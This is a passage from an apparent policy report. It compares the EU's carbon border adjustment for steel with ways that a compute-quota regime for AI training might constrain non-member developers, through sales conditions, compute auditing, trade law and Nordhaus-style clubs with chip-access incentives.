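The deduction gives foreign governments a financial reason to price carbon themselves. If the mill's government charged the full €75 a tonne, it would collect the €150,000 that would otherwise go to the EU in 2034, and the mill would pay no more on its sales to Europe. But the EU recognises only carbon prices that apply to goods for the home market as well as exports. A country whose mills send 10% of their steel to Europe would have to raise costs on the other 90% too. The incentive is therefore strongest for countries that depend heavily on European customers.

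Turkey is the clearest example. Its new emissions trading regulation took effect on 27 August 2026 (Hergüner Bilgen Üçer, *Navigating The 2026 Carbon Frontier*, 2026). Plants in the listed industries that emit more than 50,000 tonnes a year must take part in trading, while smaller ones need only monitor, report and verify their emissions. India extended its carbon market to another 208 industrial sites in January 2026, partly to prepare its exporters for CBAM. The EU also recognises schemes in China, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

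CBAM probably sped up some of these schemes, but it does not explain all of them. South Korea and China had emissions trading years before the EU charged any importer, and Turkey has a target of net zero emissions by 2053. A new scheme may have little effect at first if the government gives away most of the allowances, and the EU will then allow only a small deduction. Iceland and Norway, which already take part in the EU ETS, will apply CBAM at their own borders from January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone*.

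Other governments regard the charge as protectionism. In May 2025 Russia requested consultations with the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the first step in a formal dispute. WTO law generally forbids members to charge imports more than similar domestic goods, or to favour one trading partner over another. The EU argues that importers pay the same carbon price as European producers, with the same allowance for free allocation, and that producers from any country can deduct any carbon price they have already paid.

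One objection to this defence is that an importer without verified data must use default values, and so may pay for more carbon than was emitted in making its steel. The mark-up on default values makes this more likely. Another objection is that the EU gives credit for a carbon price but not for other costly climate rules. If a country forces its mills to install cleaner furnaces, their measured emissions fall, but their customers cannot deduct the cost of the furnaces.

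Even if the charge broke these rules, the EU could rely on exceptions for environmental measures. It would have to show that CBAM does not discriminate arbitrarily and is not a disguised restriction on trade. Basing the charge on measured emissions should help the EU's case, but exemptions that depend on European prices might not, since they serve European buyers more than the climate. The legal question is unsettled, and other countries may retaliate without waiting for a ruling.

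### What the charge does not fix

Resource shuffling means sending compliant output to the regulated market and the rest elsewhere, without changing total production. Suppose a foreign company has two mills that each make 1,000 tonnes of steel. One emits 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and the other emits 2.5. The dirtier mill initially supplies Europe, and its customers pay a carbon charge of €187,500, assuming free allocation has ended. The company then swaps the two mills' customers so that the cleaner one supplies Europe. The charge falls to €37,500, but the mills still emit 3,000 tonnes in total.

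Verified data make this easier because the EU bases the charge for each shipment on the emissions of the mill that produced it. If the EU used the average emissions of each country's mills instead, companies would gain nothing by swapping customers. But a mill that invested in cleaner production would also gain almost nothing, because the average would barely change. The December deal keeps the verified figures and gives the Commission more power to trace goods and act on documented abuse. Abuse may still be hard to prove when a company is simply selling its cleanest steel to the customers who will pay most for it.

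The scope for shuffling depends on how much clean steel a country already makes. If its clean mills can supply everything it sells to Europe, the charge may not reduce its emissions at all. If they can't, the next tonne for Europe has to come from a dirtier mill or a new clean one, and producers start to gain from investing in clean mills. The first case is more likely for a large producer that exports only a small part of its steel to Europe.

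Unlike free allowances, CBAM does not protect European producers' sales abroad. By 2034, a European mill that emits 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel would pay €150 in carbon costs on each tonne it sold to a country such as Egypt, while a rival without a carbon price would pay nothing. The German Steel Federation wants relief for exports, according to SteelOrbis' *German steelmakers welcome CBAM extension but call for swift solution*. The federation stands to gain, but its description of the problem is correct. Refunding the carbon cost at the border would fix the problem, but steelmakers would then have less reason to cut emissions from the steel they export, and other countries could challenge the refund as an export subsidy.

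CBAM also does not stop leakage through the fuel-price channel, and could slightly increase it. If the charge works as intended, some foreign mills lose European orders and use less coal, which makes coal slightly cheaper for everyone else.

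## Conditions on selling models trained outside the regime

Members of a compute quota regime could let a developer in a non-member country sell to their citizens and companies only if it met a market-access condition, which is a requirement on the product or its maker. The condition could depend on how the developer trains its models, much as the EU makes importers pay for the carbon emitted in making their steel. It would mainly affect the leakage that occurs when foreign rivals win customers from licensees, and would do nothing about leakage through cheaper chips. No country has such a condition for training compute, so its likely effects have to be inferred from related laws and simple arithmetic.

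### Three designs

Suppose members limit licensees to 10²⁷ FLOP per run, and a company in a non-member country trains a model with 3 × 10²⁷.

Members could ban anyone from offering the model in their countries. To do so, they need a limit on the compute used in each training run, not just a cap on licensees' total compute. They also need an estimate of the model's training compute that would survive a challenge in court, and the power to penalise companies that sell or host the model.

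Alternatively, members could admit a model only with certified training records. The developer would document which chips it used, for how long, and which earlier models it built on, and an approved auditor would check the documents. The compute ceiling could be the same as under exclusion, but the developer would have to prove that the model stayed within it, instead of the regulator having to prove that the model exceeded it. Certification would require a common method of measurement, trained auditors and access to data centres abroad.

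Members could also admit the model and charge for its training compute at the price that licensees pay for permits. If permits cost $100 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, the full charge for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would be $3 billion. A charge requires a market in permits, since a quota that licensees cannot trade has no price. It also requires more exact measurement than exclusion does. To exclude models, a regulator only has to determine whether a training run used more than 10²⁷ FLOP, so it can tolerate a large error for most models. With a charge, a 20% error in measuring the compute would change a $3 billion bill by $600 million.

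The charge is also harder to set for models than for steel, because each tonne of steel that enters the EU has its own emissions, whereas a developer trains a model once and can then sell it everywhere. If member markets provide 30% of the model's revenue, members might charge for 30% of its compute, or $900 million. Charging for all of it would be simpler, but if a second group of countries did the same, the developer would pay twice for one training run.

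### Why a charge suits carbon better than AI

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) finds that when a regulator does not know what compliance will cost, a price tends to work better than a limit if each extra unit does about the same harm, and a limit tends to work better if the harm rises steeply. Carbon dioxide is close to the first case. If a few mills emit more than expected because cutting emissions turned out to be expensive, the additional damage is small and the mills have paid for it.

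Training compute resembles carbon only if the concern is how many large runs take place. Most supporters of a quota worry instead that some model will cross a dangerous level of capability. A charge of $900 million would not stop a company that expected the larger model to earn it an extra $5 billion. Thirty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would incur the same charge as one run of 3 × 10²⁷, although only the single run exceeds the ceiling. Members could raise the rate sharply above 10²⁷ FLOP, but a rate high enough to deter every developer would amount to excluding those models from members' markets.

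A charge could still be useful below the ceiling. It would stop uncapped rivals from undercutting licensees that have to buy permits, and the revenue could pay for auditors. But exclusion or certification better suits a regime meant to hold back the largest run.

Members could also judge the finished model, regardless of how it was trained. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that regulators might one day use independent tests to decide whether to authorise the release of potentially high-risk frontier models. Such a rule would apply equally to models from any country and would not require audits of foreign data centres. It would discourage training abroad only if the resulting models failed the tests, so it suits a policy of capability thresholds better than a compute quota.

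### What the EU can already require

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the most developed law setting conditions on the sale of models trained elsewhere. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. Free releases count if they are part of a commercial activity. A provider from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it, so that the authorities have someone to contact. Providers must also keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources used for training.

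The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties do not cap training, but the Act already establishes that the EU can ask a foreign company how much compute it used to train a model and impose duties based on the amount.

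Recital 106 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a condition on how developers train abroad. The Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and under the recital this applies wherever the copying for training took place. The stated reason is that no provider should gain a competitive advantage in the EU by training under weaker copyright standards. A compute quota regime could use almost the same argument. However, recitals only help interpret a law and cannot create duties by themselves. Lawyers disagree about whether the binding article, which requires the policy, can extend EU copyright law to copying outside the EU.

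Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through an interface or its source code, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

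By early December 2026, there was no well-known case of the Commission fining a developer or removing a model under these powers. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and requests for documents are often confidential, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be. In September, an opinion writer in The Brussels Times doubted that the EU had much leverage, because it regulates products it does not make and cannot easily replace.

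### Training abroad in the British and Indian courts

Ordinary copyright law applies where the copying takes place, and a British case shows how easily training abroad can escape it. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), in the High Court of Justice, the picture agency Getty Images alleged that the English company behind Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, had copied millions of its photographs to train the model. Getty abandoned this claim shortly before closing submissions because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom.

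Stability did not deny the copying, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*. Stability's witnesses testified that all the training took place on cloud servers outside Britain. Getty had hoped to find some copying in Britain, since some of Stability's staff and contractors worked there, but the training process was complicated and Stability had kept limited records. The court dismissed the claim without deciding whether such training would be lawful in Britain.

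Getty also argued that the finished model was an illegal import. British law forbids a company to import an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy", which includes an article whose making would have infringed copyright in the United Kingdom. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making it in Britain would have broken the law. It did not claim that the model contained any of its pictures.

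The court accepted half of this argument. *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) explains that an article can be intangible, so a downloaded model is not exempt just because it is a file. But an infringing copy has to contain the work at some point. In an older case, a court had treated a memory chip as an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held data from a video game. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a photograph. They fill 3.44 gigabytes, while one dataset used in the training fills about 220 terabytes. An extract from the judgment in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) shows that it made no difference that Stability had copied the pictures while making the model. The court concluded that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy" (quoted in SiliconANGLE,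 2025).

The law firm A&O Shearman, in *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*, infers that a company can deploy a foreign-trained model in Britain without exposing it to British copyright law, provided that the model neither stores nor reproduces protected works. That may change, because in a December 2025 ruling in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the High Court of Justice let Getty appeal on the grounds that the point was new, important and open to reasonable disagreement. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the hearing before the Court of Appeal in 2026. The appeal cannot revive the abandoned claim about training. If Getty won, however, British law would treat a model as unlawful because of how its developer made it abroad, which would suit a compute quota regime.

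Other courts have found ways to apply their own law. Mondaq's *AI And Copyright* reports that in November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models contained German song lyrics that users could retrieve. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court considered a claim against OpenAI by the news agency ANI. According to the law firm AZB & Partners (2026), the court held that Indian copyright law could apply although OpenAI's servers were abroad, because the servers were only the last step in a chain that began when OpenAI accessed the articles from India. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk's *Delhi High Court Rules on ANI’s Copyright Claims Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the interim ruling also found that the training did not infringe copyright. OpenAI appealed against the ruling's reach on 21 November, and the court set a hearing for 5 December, according to Mint's *OpenAI Challenges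 Delhi High Court Ruling On India’s Copyright Law* (2026).

Members of a quota regime could not rely on the Munich reasoning, because training with excess compute leaves nothing in the model comparable to a song lyric. The Indian reasoning might help against a licensee whose engineers start a foreign run from offices in a member country, since part of the activity then takes place there. To act against a foreign company with no staff in a member country, members would need a law that explicitly makes the size of the training run a condition of sale.

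### Measuring foreign training compute

Nobody can read the training compute off a finished model. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each piece of text and D is the number of pieces (tokens) in its training data. Someone with a copy of the model can find N but not D. A model with 5 × 10¹¹ such parameters takes about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens and 3 × 10²⁶ on 100 trillion, and the two files have the same size. If the developer sells only access to the model, a regulator may not even know N. Nor are tests of ability a reliable substitute, since a company with better algorithms can reach the same score with less compute.

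The best reply is to inspect the computing rather than the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* points out that outside parties such as cloud companies can verify how much compute a customer used without learning the details of its model. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* adds that auditors could receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. They could also send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. Inspectors would then visit to check for tampering and confirm that the chips match the reports.

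These methods depend on cooperation, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. In Getty's case, thin records helped the company that had kept them, but under certification they would keep its model out of the market. Members could also use a default value for developers without records, as the EU does for steel. For example, if a company is known to have 100,000 H100s, members could assume that it ran all of them for 90 days, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. A company that had used less would have good reason to prove it. This approach is weakest against a company with hidden chips, especially if its government helps to hide them.

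Members would also have to agree on what computing to count. *Training Compute Thresholds* reported in 2024 that there was no standard method and recommended counting only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added around 1%, and 14% in the largest typical case. That advice is out of date for frontier models if reinforcement learning now takes up a large share of American developers' computing. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act suggests also counting fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

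Even the broader definition leaves a gap for distillation. A developer could train a large model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, keep it private, then use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a small model on its answers and sell that one. Counting the compute used to generate the answers would add little, because running a model takes far less compute than training it. To close the gap, the records would have to include the training compute of every model that supplied data, and a developer that distilled a competitor's model would not know this figure.

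### Downloads and remote services

Customs officers cannot stop an open-weight model at the border as they can a truckload of steel, because anyone can download it from a foreign website. Copies also remain after the original disappears. The Brussels Times article makes the general point that customs "hardly stop digital goods, no matter how risky".

Members have some control over how a model is used after it is downloaded. A model with 10¹² parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Holding it in memory requires at least 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, so most people and companies would have to rent the hardware. Members could ban cloud companies and model marketplaces on their territory from hosting uncertified models, and ban businesses from building products on them. They could enforce these bans because the companies have offices, bank accounts and licences to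 lose.

This would remove most legal commercial use of a large open-weight model in member countries. It would not stop a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service from using one, and smaller models run on equipment that many people own. It would also put little pressure on the developer, because a company that gives its model away loses few sales to members, though it may lose influence and paying customers for its other services.

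Users inside the regime can also reach foreign services by paying for a subscription through an intermediary or disguising their location. Anthropic's experience with thousands of fraudulent accounts shows how persistent such users can be even when the provider wants to keep them out, and a foreign provider that ignores the quota may not want to block them.

Members could ban payments for uncertified AI services, as the United States did for online gambling. In 2006 it prohibited financial companies from processing payments for illegal gambling websites. PartyGaming, then one of the largest operators, stopped accepting American players for real money within weeks, while some privately owned competitors stayed until prosecutors acted against them in 2011. A ban on payments for uncertified AI services would probably drive out companies with shareholders and other business in member countries,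 and lead some customers to switch to competitors with less to lose. The remaining leakage might be smaller for AI, because much of the money comes from businesses that would not risk prosecution to use a slightly better model.

### Shuffled and unsold models

A developer could sell a compliant model to members and a larger one to everybody else. A steelmaker needs a clean mill for this kind of resource shuffling, but it may cost an AI developer almost nothing, because every large training run passes through smaller amounts of compute on the way. The company in the example could save a copy of its model when the run was slightly below 10²⁷ FLOP, finish that copy with a little further training, and offer it to members, while the original run continued to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Customers in member countries would get a weaker model, and the world's largest run would be as large as before.

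Members can prevent this by attaching the condition to the developer instead of the model. A company could then sell to members only if neither it nor any affiliate had exceeded the ceiling anywhere. A developer that exceeded it would lose the whole market, rather than just the small difference in sales between two models. Members would also have to decide when two companies are really one, because a developer might set up a formally independent company for its large runs and share staff, code or data with it. Competition and sanctions authorities already trace ownership and control in such cases, though they need time and sometimes fail.

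A condition on the developer is also the best way to deal with models that companies train for their own use. A developer might keep its strongest model private and use it to write code or run experiments. The AI Act would generally not cover a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, and it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. If members judge a company by all its training, a company that exceeds the ceiling in private cannot sell them its weaker models either. Private runs are harder to detect than products, so the condition's effectiveness depends on the quality of the audits.

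Sales conditions would not deter a military laboratory or any other government project that sells nothing, because it has no revenue in member markets to lose. Members would have to rely on chip controls, intelligence and diplomacy instead.

### How much revenue is at stake

The pressure that a condition creates depends on what a developer earns from members. Let m be the share of its revenue that comes from member markets, and suppose that exceeding the ceiling would raise its revenue in all other markets by a fraction g. If it complies, it keeps revenue of 1. If it exceeds the ceiling and members shut it out, it earns

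(1 − m)(1 + g).

A developer that exceeds the compute ceiling loses its sales inside the regime, a share m of its total, but may increase its sales elsewhere by a fraction g. It does better by complying as long as g is smaller than m ÷ (1 − m). If m is 20%, exceeding the ceiling pays only if it raises sales elsewhere by more than 25%. This calculation ignores the cost of the larger training run, which favours compliance, and any government subsidy, which favours exceeding the ceiling.

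Most AI companies don't publish their AI revenue by country, so the figures in the table are for whole companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, earned 49% of its 2024 revenue in the United States and 29% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to its annual report. The EU's share was therefore at most 29%. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China.

| Developer | Members | m | Gain elsewhere that would offset the loss |
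|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | EU | At most 29% | At most 41% |
| Alphabet | United States | 49% | 96% |
| Alphabet | United States and EU | 49–78% | 96–355% |
| ByteDance | Every country except China | About 25% | About 33% |

On these numbers, a market-access condition is most effective at keeping members' own companies from leaving. If an American licensee moved its headquarters to a non-member to train without a limit, it would have to roughly double its sales in the rest of the world to replace its American customers. The EU acting alone would have moderate leverage over American developers. Even a regime of every country except China would have only moderate leverage over ByteDance, and that assumes members would ban all its products, including TikTok, because of how it trains its models. If they banned only the models, the revenue at stake would be much smaller.

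Companies that mainly sell AI in China or publish their models have even less to lose. The amount their models are used abroad can overstate how much they earn there. According to The Brussels Times article, American models' share of the text processed through the marketplace OpenRouter fell from about 70% to 30% in a year. But DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million tokens of input, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $5. If all American models had the higher price and all others the lower one, the American companies would still collect 94% of the money. Chinese developers could therefore lose many foreign users without losing much income, and a state that wanted them to continue could replace the lost income.

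Members would also be worse off, because their businesses would lose access to cheap models. The more popular those models become, the harder it will be for governments to defend the condition at home. This may be a bigger obstacle than developers' willingness to give up sales.

### Trade law

The government of an excluded developer would probably complain to the WTO, which has different rules for goods and services. WTO members have never settled whether a downloaded product is a good, a service or something else. Paid access to a model on a foreign server looks like a service, so a dispute would more likely fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS).

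Under GATS, a country must treat services from all WTO members equally. It must also open its market and treat foreign suppliers like its own, but only in sectors where it has promised to do so. Many countries made these promises for computer services in the 1990s, and the wording does not mention AI models. A WTO panel would have to decide whether the promises cover them, and whether a model trained with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP is "like" one trained with 10²⁷. If the two do the same work for customers, the foreign developer has a fairly strong argument that they are alike.

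The dispute over American gambling law is again the closest precedent. Antigua complained about the ban on remote gambling, and in 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the United States had promised to open this market and that a complete ban amounted to a quota of zero. It accepted that the ban protected public morals, which GATS permits. But the United States lost on one point because it had not shown that the ban applied equally to American companies that took remote bets on horse races.

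Members of a quota regime would face the same test. GATS contains exceptions for measures needed to protect public order or human life and health, so an exclusion could be lawful if the danger were well documented and licensees faced the same ceiling. Exempting a favoured domestic company would damage that defence as much as the exemption for horse races did. The charge would face a similar objection if licensees received their permits free and foreign developers had to pay. GATS also lacks the exception for conserving natural resources that the EU can invoke for its carbon charge on goods.

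Governments might prefer the security exception, which lets a country take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests. It applies only in certain circumstances, such as war or another "emergency in international relations". In a 2019 dispute between Russia and Ukraine, a WTO panel held that it could review whether such an emergency existed. The United States maintains that each government decides this for itself. A general danger from advanced AI does not clearly qualify, though a crisis between two countries over a particular project might.

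A WTO ruling against the regime might have little direct effect. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so a government that loses before a panel can usually appeal and leave the case undecided. The more realistic risk is that the other country retaliates without waiting for a judgment.

The charge also raises the question of customs duties. From 1998, WTO members repeatedly promised not to impose them on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films and software. This promise, known as the e-commerce moratorium, expired in March 2026 at a conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) gives the date as 30 March. The Office of the US Trade Representative blamed Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 in its *Press Release Regarding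 the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026). The two countries had wanted a two-year extension, according to Jose's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026).

The moratorium had also lapsed after failed conferences in 1999 and 2003, but members were not disputing the moratorium itself at the time, and they later restored it. It was never enforceable through WTO disputes. Jose thinks practical difficulties did even more than the promise to prevent such duties, and does not expect many countries to impose them soon. Negotiations on a new text continued after Yaoundé, and in May Turkey said it would no longer block a temporary extension.

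Meanwhile, 67 WTO members agreed in March on a way to apply an Agreement on Electronic Commerce among themselves before it becomes part of WTO law. The agreement bans customs duties on electronic transmissions, and its parties expect the ban to be permanent. Another group, with 23 members as of May, has promised since 8 May not to impose such duties on each other. Both commitments cover the content of a transmission as well as the medium that carries it, so a duty on a downloaded model would break either one if the importing and exporting countries had both joined it.

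However, these commitments do not prevent ordinary domestic taxes, and a compute charge need not be a customs duty. Members could collect the charge from every developer that sells a model on their market, at the same rate for licensees and foreign developers, with credit for permits already bought. It would then resemble a sales tax more than a tariff, and the dispute would be about whether it treats foreign developers no worse than domestic ones.

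## How outsiders might be brought into the regime

Chip controls, border charges and sales conditions are all meant to limit training in countries that stay outside a quota regime. They work least well against a country that has its own chips and customers and a government that wants the training to continue. Members might do better to persuade such countries to join. Every new member would leave licensees and investors with one fewer outside country to move to, and in the carbon models, leakage falls as a coalition grows.

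Staying out of the regime can be more attractive than joining. If a quota makes AI safer, it does so for everyone, including free riders, the countries that benefit without limiting their own training. A free rider may also earn money by hosting training that members have restricted. If it trains large models itself, it could even take the lead in AI while members hold back. Climate policy offers free riders no comparable advantage.

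### Why voluntary agreements stay weak

The American economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, explains free-riding with a simple model. Each country chooses the carbon price that suits it best. It bears the full cost of cutting its emissions but counts only the damage that those emissions do at home. If damage is proportional to the size of each economy, the price it chooses is

its share of world output × the worldwide damage from one tonne of carbon dioxide.

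If the world had ten equal economies and a tonne of carbon dioxide did $25 of damage, a country that counted only its own share of the damage would charge $2.50, a tenth of the efficient price. Real economies differ in size, and Nordhaus puts their average price at about 12% of the efficient one.

Agreements help less than one might hope. Two countries can both gain by charging a price that reflects the damage to both. But each additional member pushes the agreed price further above what any country would choose alone, so a member saves more by leaving while still benefiting from the remaining members' cuts. If all countries are identical, only groups of two or three hold together in the model.

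### A tariff on everyone outside

Nordhaus proposes a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the goods' carbon content. CBAM charges only for the carbon in particular products. Nordhaus thinks such charges do little to make countries join, because most emissions come from producing things that aren't exported. The United States exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so a charge on the carbon in that electricity would put almost no pressure on it.

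He tested the idea in a model of the world economy with 15 countries and regions. One example concerns the United States when all other high-income countries have joined a club with a carbon price of $25. The figures are net benefits in billions of dollars a year.

| Tariff on non-members | United States joins | United States stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
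| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Nordhaus then ran the model for four carbon prices and for tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. Even a coalition that started with the countries bound by the Kyoto Protocol dissolved. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of about 2% was enough to get every region to join, and at $50, a tariff of 5% achieved more than 90% of the possible gains.

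With a target carbon price of $100, the club mostly failed. Some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff, and at medium tariffs the average global carbon price was lower than with a $50 target. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the target, but the harm from the tariff does not rise with it. The tariff also hurts less as countries leave, because fewer members remain to impose it.

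The same pattern would probably hold for compute. A loose quota would cost members little, and a mild penalty might persuade most countries to accept it. A quota strict enough to stop the growth of frontier training is closer to the $100 case and would need a much stronger incentive than a small tariff.

### Retaliation and other objections

The most serious objection to the tariff is that outsiders may retaliate. Nordhaus assumes they do not, and proposes changing trade law to permit the tariff and prohibit retaliation. A government that refuses to join the club has little reason to accept that change.

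His example with a 4% tariff indicates how much depends on this assumption. The United States gains $36.7 billion a year from trade if it joins, because it collects the tariff from the remaining outsiders. If their retaliation wiped out that gain, joining would still leave the United States $7.4 billion better off than staying out. It would do better outside if retaliation turned the gain into a loss of more than $7.4 billion.

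Members also have more reason to carry out a tariff threat than a chip ban, because in the model a country benefits from imposing a small tariff. Nordhaus contrasts this with European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which probably raise energy prices in Europe too. Withholding chips would likewise hurt members, because their chipmakers would lose customers. That loss is small while chips are scarce and other buyers are waiting, but a quota would reduce licensees' demand for chips and make foreign customers harder to give up.

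Nordhaus acknowledges that his club could endanger the world trading system, and presents it as an extended example rather than a proposal for a treaty. He also leaves out the possibility of a catastrophic threshold beyond which damage is unlimited, which many supporters of a compute quota fear. A government that shared this fear would have a reason to restrain its own developers even without a penalty. Scher and colleagues rely heavily on this motive, expecting most countries to sign once they understand the danger. But they write that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

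Real treaties offer some evidence that penalties work. Nordhaus cites a review by the economist Scott Barrett, which found that very few treaties on global public goods made countries do much more than they would have done anyway. The few that did included penalties unrelated to the treaty's subject, or at least outside its ordinary workings.

Parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. Developing countries received extra time and, after a 1990 agreement, money to adapt their industries. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every country did. But manufacturers could replace most of the chemicals at a tolerable cost, whereas a developer that wants the most capable model has no good substitute for a large training run.

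### What the AI proposals offer

Four proposals for governing advanced AI would use access to chips, trade or AI services to induce countries to join. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues would cap training compute. The other three would require members to regulate frontier AI, but a quota regime could offer the same inducements.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Parties to the NPT may export nuclear material only to countries that accept international safeguards. Under Belfield's agreement, members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips to a country only if an international agency had found its regulation of frontier AI adequate. A country that failed the assessment could try again. Ordinary computing would remain unrestricted, since he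 estimates that the best AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips.

Robert Trager and co-authors proposed jurisdictional certification in 2023. An international organisation, modelled on those that oversee aviation, shipping and action against money laundering, would certify whole countries rather than companies or models. Members would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export chips to such a country. A country might have to apply both rules to keep its own certificate, which would discourage members from quietly trading with outsiders.

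*Chips for Peace*, a 2024 essay by Cullen O'Keefe, proposes that a group of countries regulate frontier AI at home and share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. Members would also work together, for example through export controls on AI hardware and cloud computing, to stop non-members from undermining these commitments. The essay takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

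Scher and colleagues' draft has the harshest penalties. Members would apply its export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and would also need special permission to sell non-members any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. That technology has been in commercial use since about 2011 and is common in everyday electronics.

| Proposal | What members gain | What outsiders lose |
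|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Large imports of the best AI chips | Those imports, until they meet the standard |
| Jurisdictional certification | Open trade in AI products | Sales of goods that involve AI, and perhaps access to chips |
| Chips for Peace | A share in the benefits of safe frontier AI | AI hardware and cloud computing |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | AI chips under supervision, and the use of existing models | AI chips, chipmaking tools and, without permission, many ordinary chips |

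Scher and colleagues' draft would still let outsiders rent chips inside member countries, because inspectors there would check that nobody used them for forbidden training. This access weakens the penalty for staying outside the regime, but it also gives countries a peaceful alternative to building their own data centres. The draft's commentary suggests that members could withdraw this access too if necessary.

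### Countries that import their chips

A country has a financial reason to join if

V + S > C,

where V is the value of what members would otherwise withhold, S is the extra safety it gets from its own restraint, and C is what it gives up by obeying the quota. Suppose a country with no chip industry would lose $10 billion a year without foreign chips and gives up only $1 billion by forgoing large training runs. It gains from joining even if it attaches no value to safety. These figures are invented, but the Gulf states' position is probably similar.

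The United Arab Emirates' agreement with Washington allows it to import 500,000 chips a year. These would cost about $16 billion at roughly $31,000 each, the price that Scher and colleagues' figures imply for an H100. Most of the country's AI plans depend on these imports. Under a quota, it could still use the chips to serve customers, so it would mainly lose the chance to host frontier training.

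Hosting frontier training could be worth a lot to a country if every other country restricted it. Belfield imagines a country becoming a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven, and asks why chip-making countries would sell to it. This argument is persuasive if those countries have quotas of their own to protect, but it fails if the United States is outside the regime and willing to supply the haven.

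Belfield also argues that countries cannot easily stockpile chips, because a new generation soon makes the old one uncompetitive. They must keep buying, so members can keep applying pressure. A quota would weaken this argument, because if members stopped building larger models, three-year-old chips could still be enough to match the frontier. A country could then join, import chips for a few years and leave.

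Scher and colleagues try to prevent this with an unusually strict exit rule. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A country determined to race ahead might refuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in the draft's commentary that North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

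Even countries with much to gain may object to the terms. Belfield expects that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent losing access to chips until their regulation met the standard. As members, they would also have to admit foreign inspectors to data centres that they regard as national projects.

### A great power with its own chips

For China, C is much larger. Obeying a quota could mean giving up its attempt to catch up with the United States and any military advantage it hopes to gain. If C were $60 billion a year and V only $20 billion, the Chinese government would have to value the extra safety at more than $40 billion a year for joining to be worthwhile. A tighter quota would raise C further, perhaps without raising V.

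Members have little left to threaten China with. The United States already restricts China's access to the best chips, so a rule against selling them to non-members would change less for China than for the Gulf states. An offer to lift the restrictions would be a stronger incentive. Belfield presents his proposed agreement as a path to looser controls if China can prove that its AI development is safe. But China would keep the chips it had bought as a member if it left, and many American politicians want the controls precisely to keep China behind.

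China has objected to these controls since the two governments began to discuss AI. At their first official talks on the subject, in Geneva in May 2024, it protested against American restrictions on its AI sector, according to the state broadcaster Radio China. A club led by the United States that made chips conditional on good behaviour could easily look like the same policy. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, thinks that discussing chip exports in separate meetings could improve the atmosphere of AI talks. That might help talks about accidents, but a club has to discuss chips because they are what it has to offer.

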